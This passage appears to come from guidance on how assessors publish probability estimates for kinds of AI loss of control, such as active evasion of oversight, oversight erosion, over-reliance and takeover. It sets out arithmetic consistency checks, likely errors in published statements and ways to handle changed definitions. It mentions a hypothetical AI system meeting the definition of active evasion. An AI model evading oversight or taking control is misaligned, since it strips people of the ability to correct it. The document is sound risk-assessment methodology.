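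The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers agree in criticising likelihood words without numbers. A body that refuses to give probabilities therefore does better to rank the kinds of loss of control by likelihood than to label them "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

### Checks before publication

An author or reviewer can make these checks with a pocket calculator.

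1. No notion is more likely than a wider one that contains it. Active evasion that ends in takeover can have at most the 5% of takeover. The check also applies to dates, since everything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040.
2. The likelihood of at least one is no lower than the largest row and no higher than the sum of the rows. In the specimen, it has to lie between 30% and 70%.
3. Conditional probabilities agree in both directions. Active evasion has a likelihood of 15%, and 53% of that is 8%. Oversight erosion has a likelihood of 20%, and 40% of that is also 8%.
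4. The categories of a partition add up to 100%, apart from rounding. If the specimen also gave a likelihood for "none of the four", it would have to be 59%.
5. Each expert's answers are consistent before anyone combines them.

The upper limit in the second check and all of the fourth check work for averages but can fail for medians, which may not add up even when each expert's answers do.

The fifth check is necessary because averaging can hide an error. Suppose one expert gives over-reliance 30% and the total 25%, which is impossible. Another gives over-reliance 20% and the total 41%. The averages, 25% and 33%, look consistent. A reviewer who sees only the published table cannot find this error, so the assessors should publish the individual answers without names. If the first expert declines to change her answers, the assessors can leave her out of the average total and say so in a note.

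If a statement ranks the notions by likelihood without giving numbers, the reviewer can check the ranking against the table of relations. A notion cannot rank above one that contains it, and "at least one of the four" cannot rank below any of them.

### Mistakes in published statements

No AI assessment has yet published a table like the first specimen, so these mistakes are predictions about what could go wrong.

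The total may rise because the list has grown longer, even if the world has become no more dangerous. Suppose the assessors add a fifth notion, crashes among AI systems that happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, with a likelihood of 10%. If 6 of every 10 futures with such a crash also contain at least one of the other four notions, the total should rise by only 4 points, from 41% to 45%. A published total of 51% would suggest that someone had added the full 10% without checking the overlap. If the assessors merely split active evasion into two rows, the total should not change.

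Rewording a definition between editions can shift the reported likelihood, and readers may mistake the shift for a trend. This may have happened if the likelihood jumps in the same edition that rewords its definition, while the evidence column barely changes. Readers can spot this only if every edition prints its definitions in full.

Journalists may report the figure for one kind of loss of control as the total. "Experts see 5% chance of losing control of AI" would be wrong, and so would the same headline with 30%, because each figure covers only one kind. Readers can detect the mistake by comparing the headline with the table. Assessors can make it less likely by writing a headline themselves that names the kind: "Experts put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 5%, and of any of four kinds of loss of control at 41%."

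A forecast may also remain in the table after the event has happened. If an AI system met the definition of active evasion in 2029, the likelihood of active evasion by 2040 would be 100%, and so would the likelihood of at least one of the four notions occurring. A 2030 edition that still gave 15% and 41% would be out of date. The assessors should move the event to a list of what has occurred and ask a new question, such as how many further cases there will be by 2040. They also need a new estimate of the likelihood that at least one of the other three notions will occur. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face breach already separates what the incident shows from possible future developments.

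### Changing the definitions

Assessors will have to change some definitions as they learn from incidents. They can keep the series readable by reporting likelihoods under both the old and new definitions in one edition and using only the new one afterwards. For example, if they decide that a 30-day minimum for active evasion is too strict and shorten it to 7 days, one edition would give a likelihood for each minimum, and later editions would give only the 7-day figure.

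| Edition | Minimum duration | Active evasion | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 days | 15% | 41% |
| 2028 | 30 days | 17% | 42% |
| 2028 | 7 days | 26% | 47% |
| 2029 | 7 days | 24% | 46% |

Someone who saw only one figure per year would see 15%, 26% and 24% and conclude that the danger had risen sharply in 2028. The double entry shows that the experts' estimate for active evasion rose by 2 points and that the new wording added the other 9. The total also needs two entries, because it depends on the same definition. The same experts should answer both versions, with half of them starting with the old one. Each expert's answer for 7 days must be at least as high as for 30 days, because every case that meets the 30-day minimum also meets the 7-day minimum.

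If the assessors merge oversight erosion and over-reliance, they have to subtract the overlap, so the new row should show 35%, not 50%. If they split a notion, they should print the old row once more above its parts.

If the deadline is fixed, each new edition covers a shorter period, so the likelihood falls even when the annual risk stays the same. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the probability of an event by the end of 2040 is about 12% when assessed at the end of 2027 and just under 10% three years later. Assessors can print the likelihood for the next ten years beside the one for the period to the end of 2040, so that readers can compare editions over periods of equal length.
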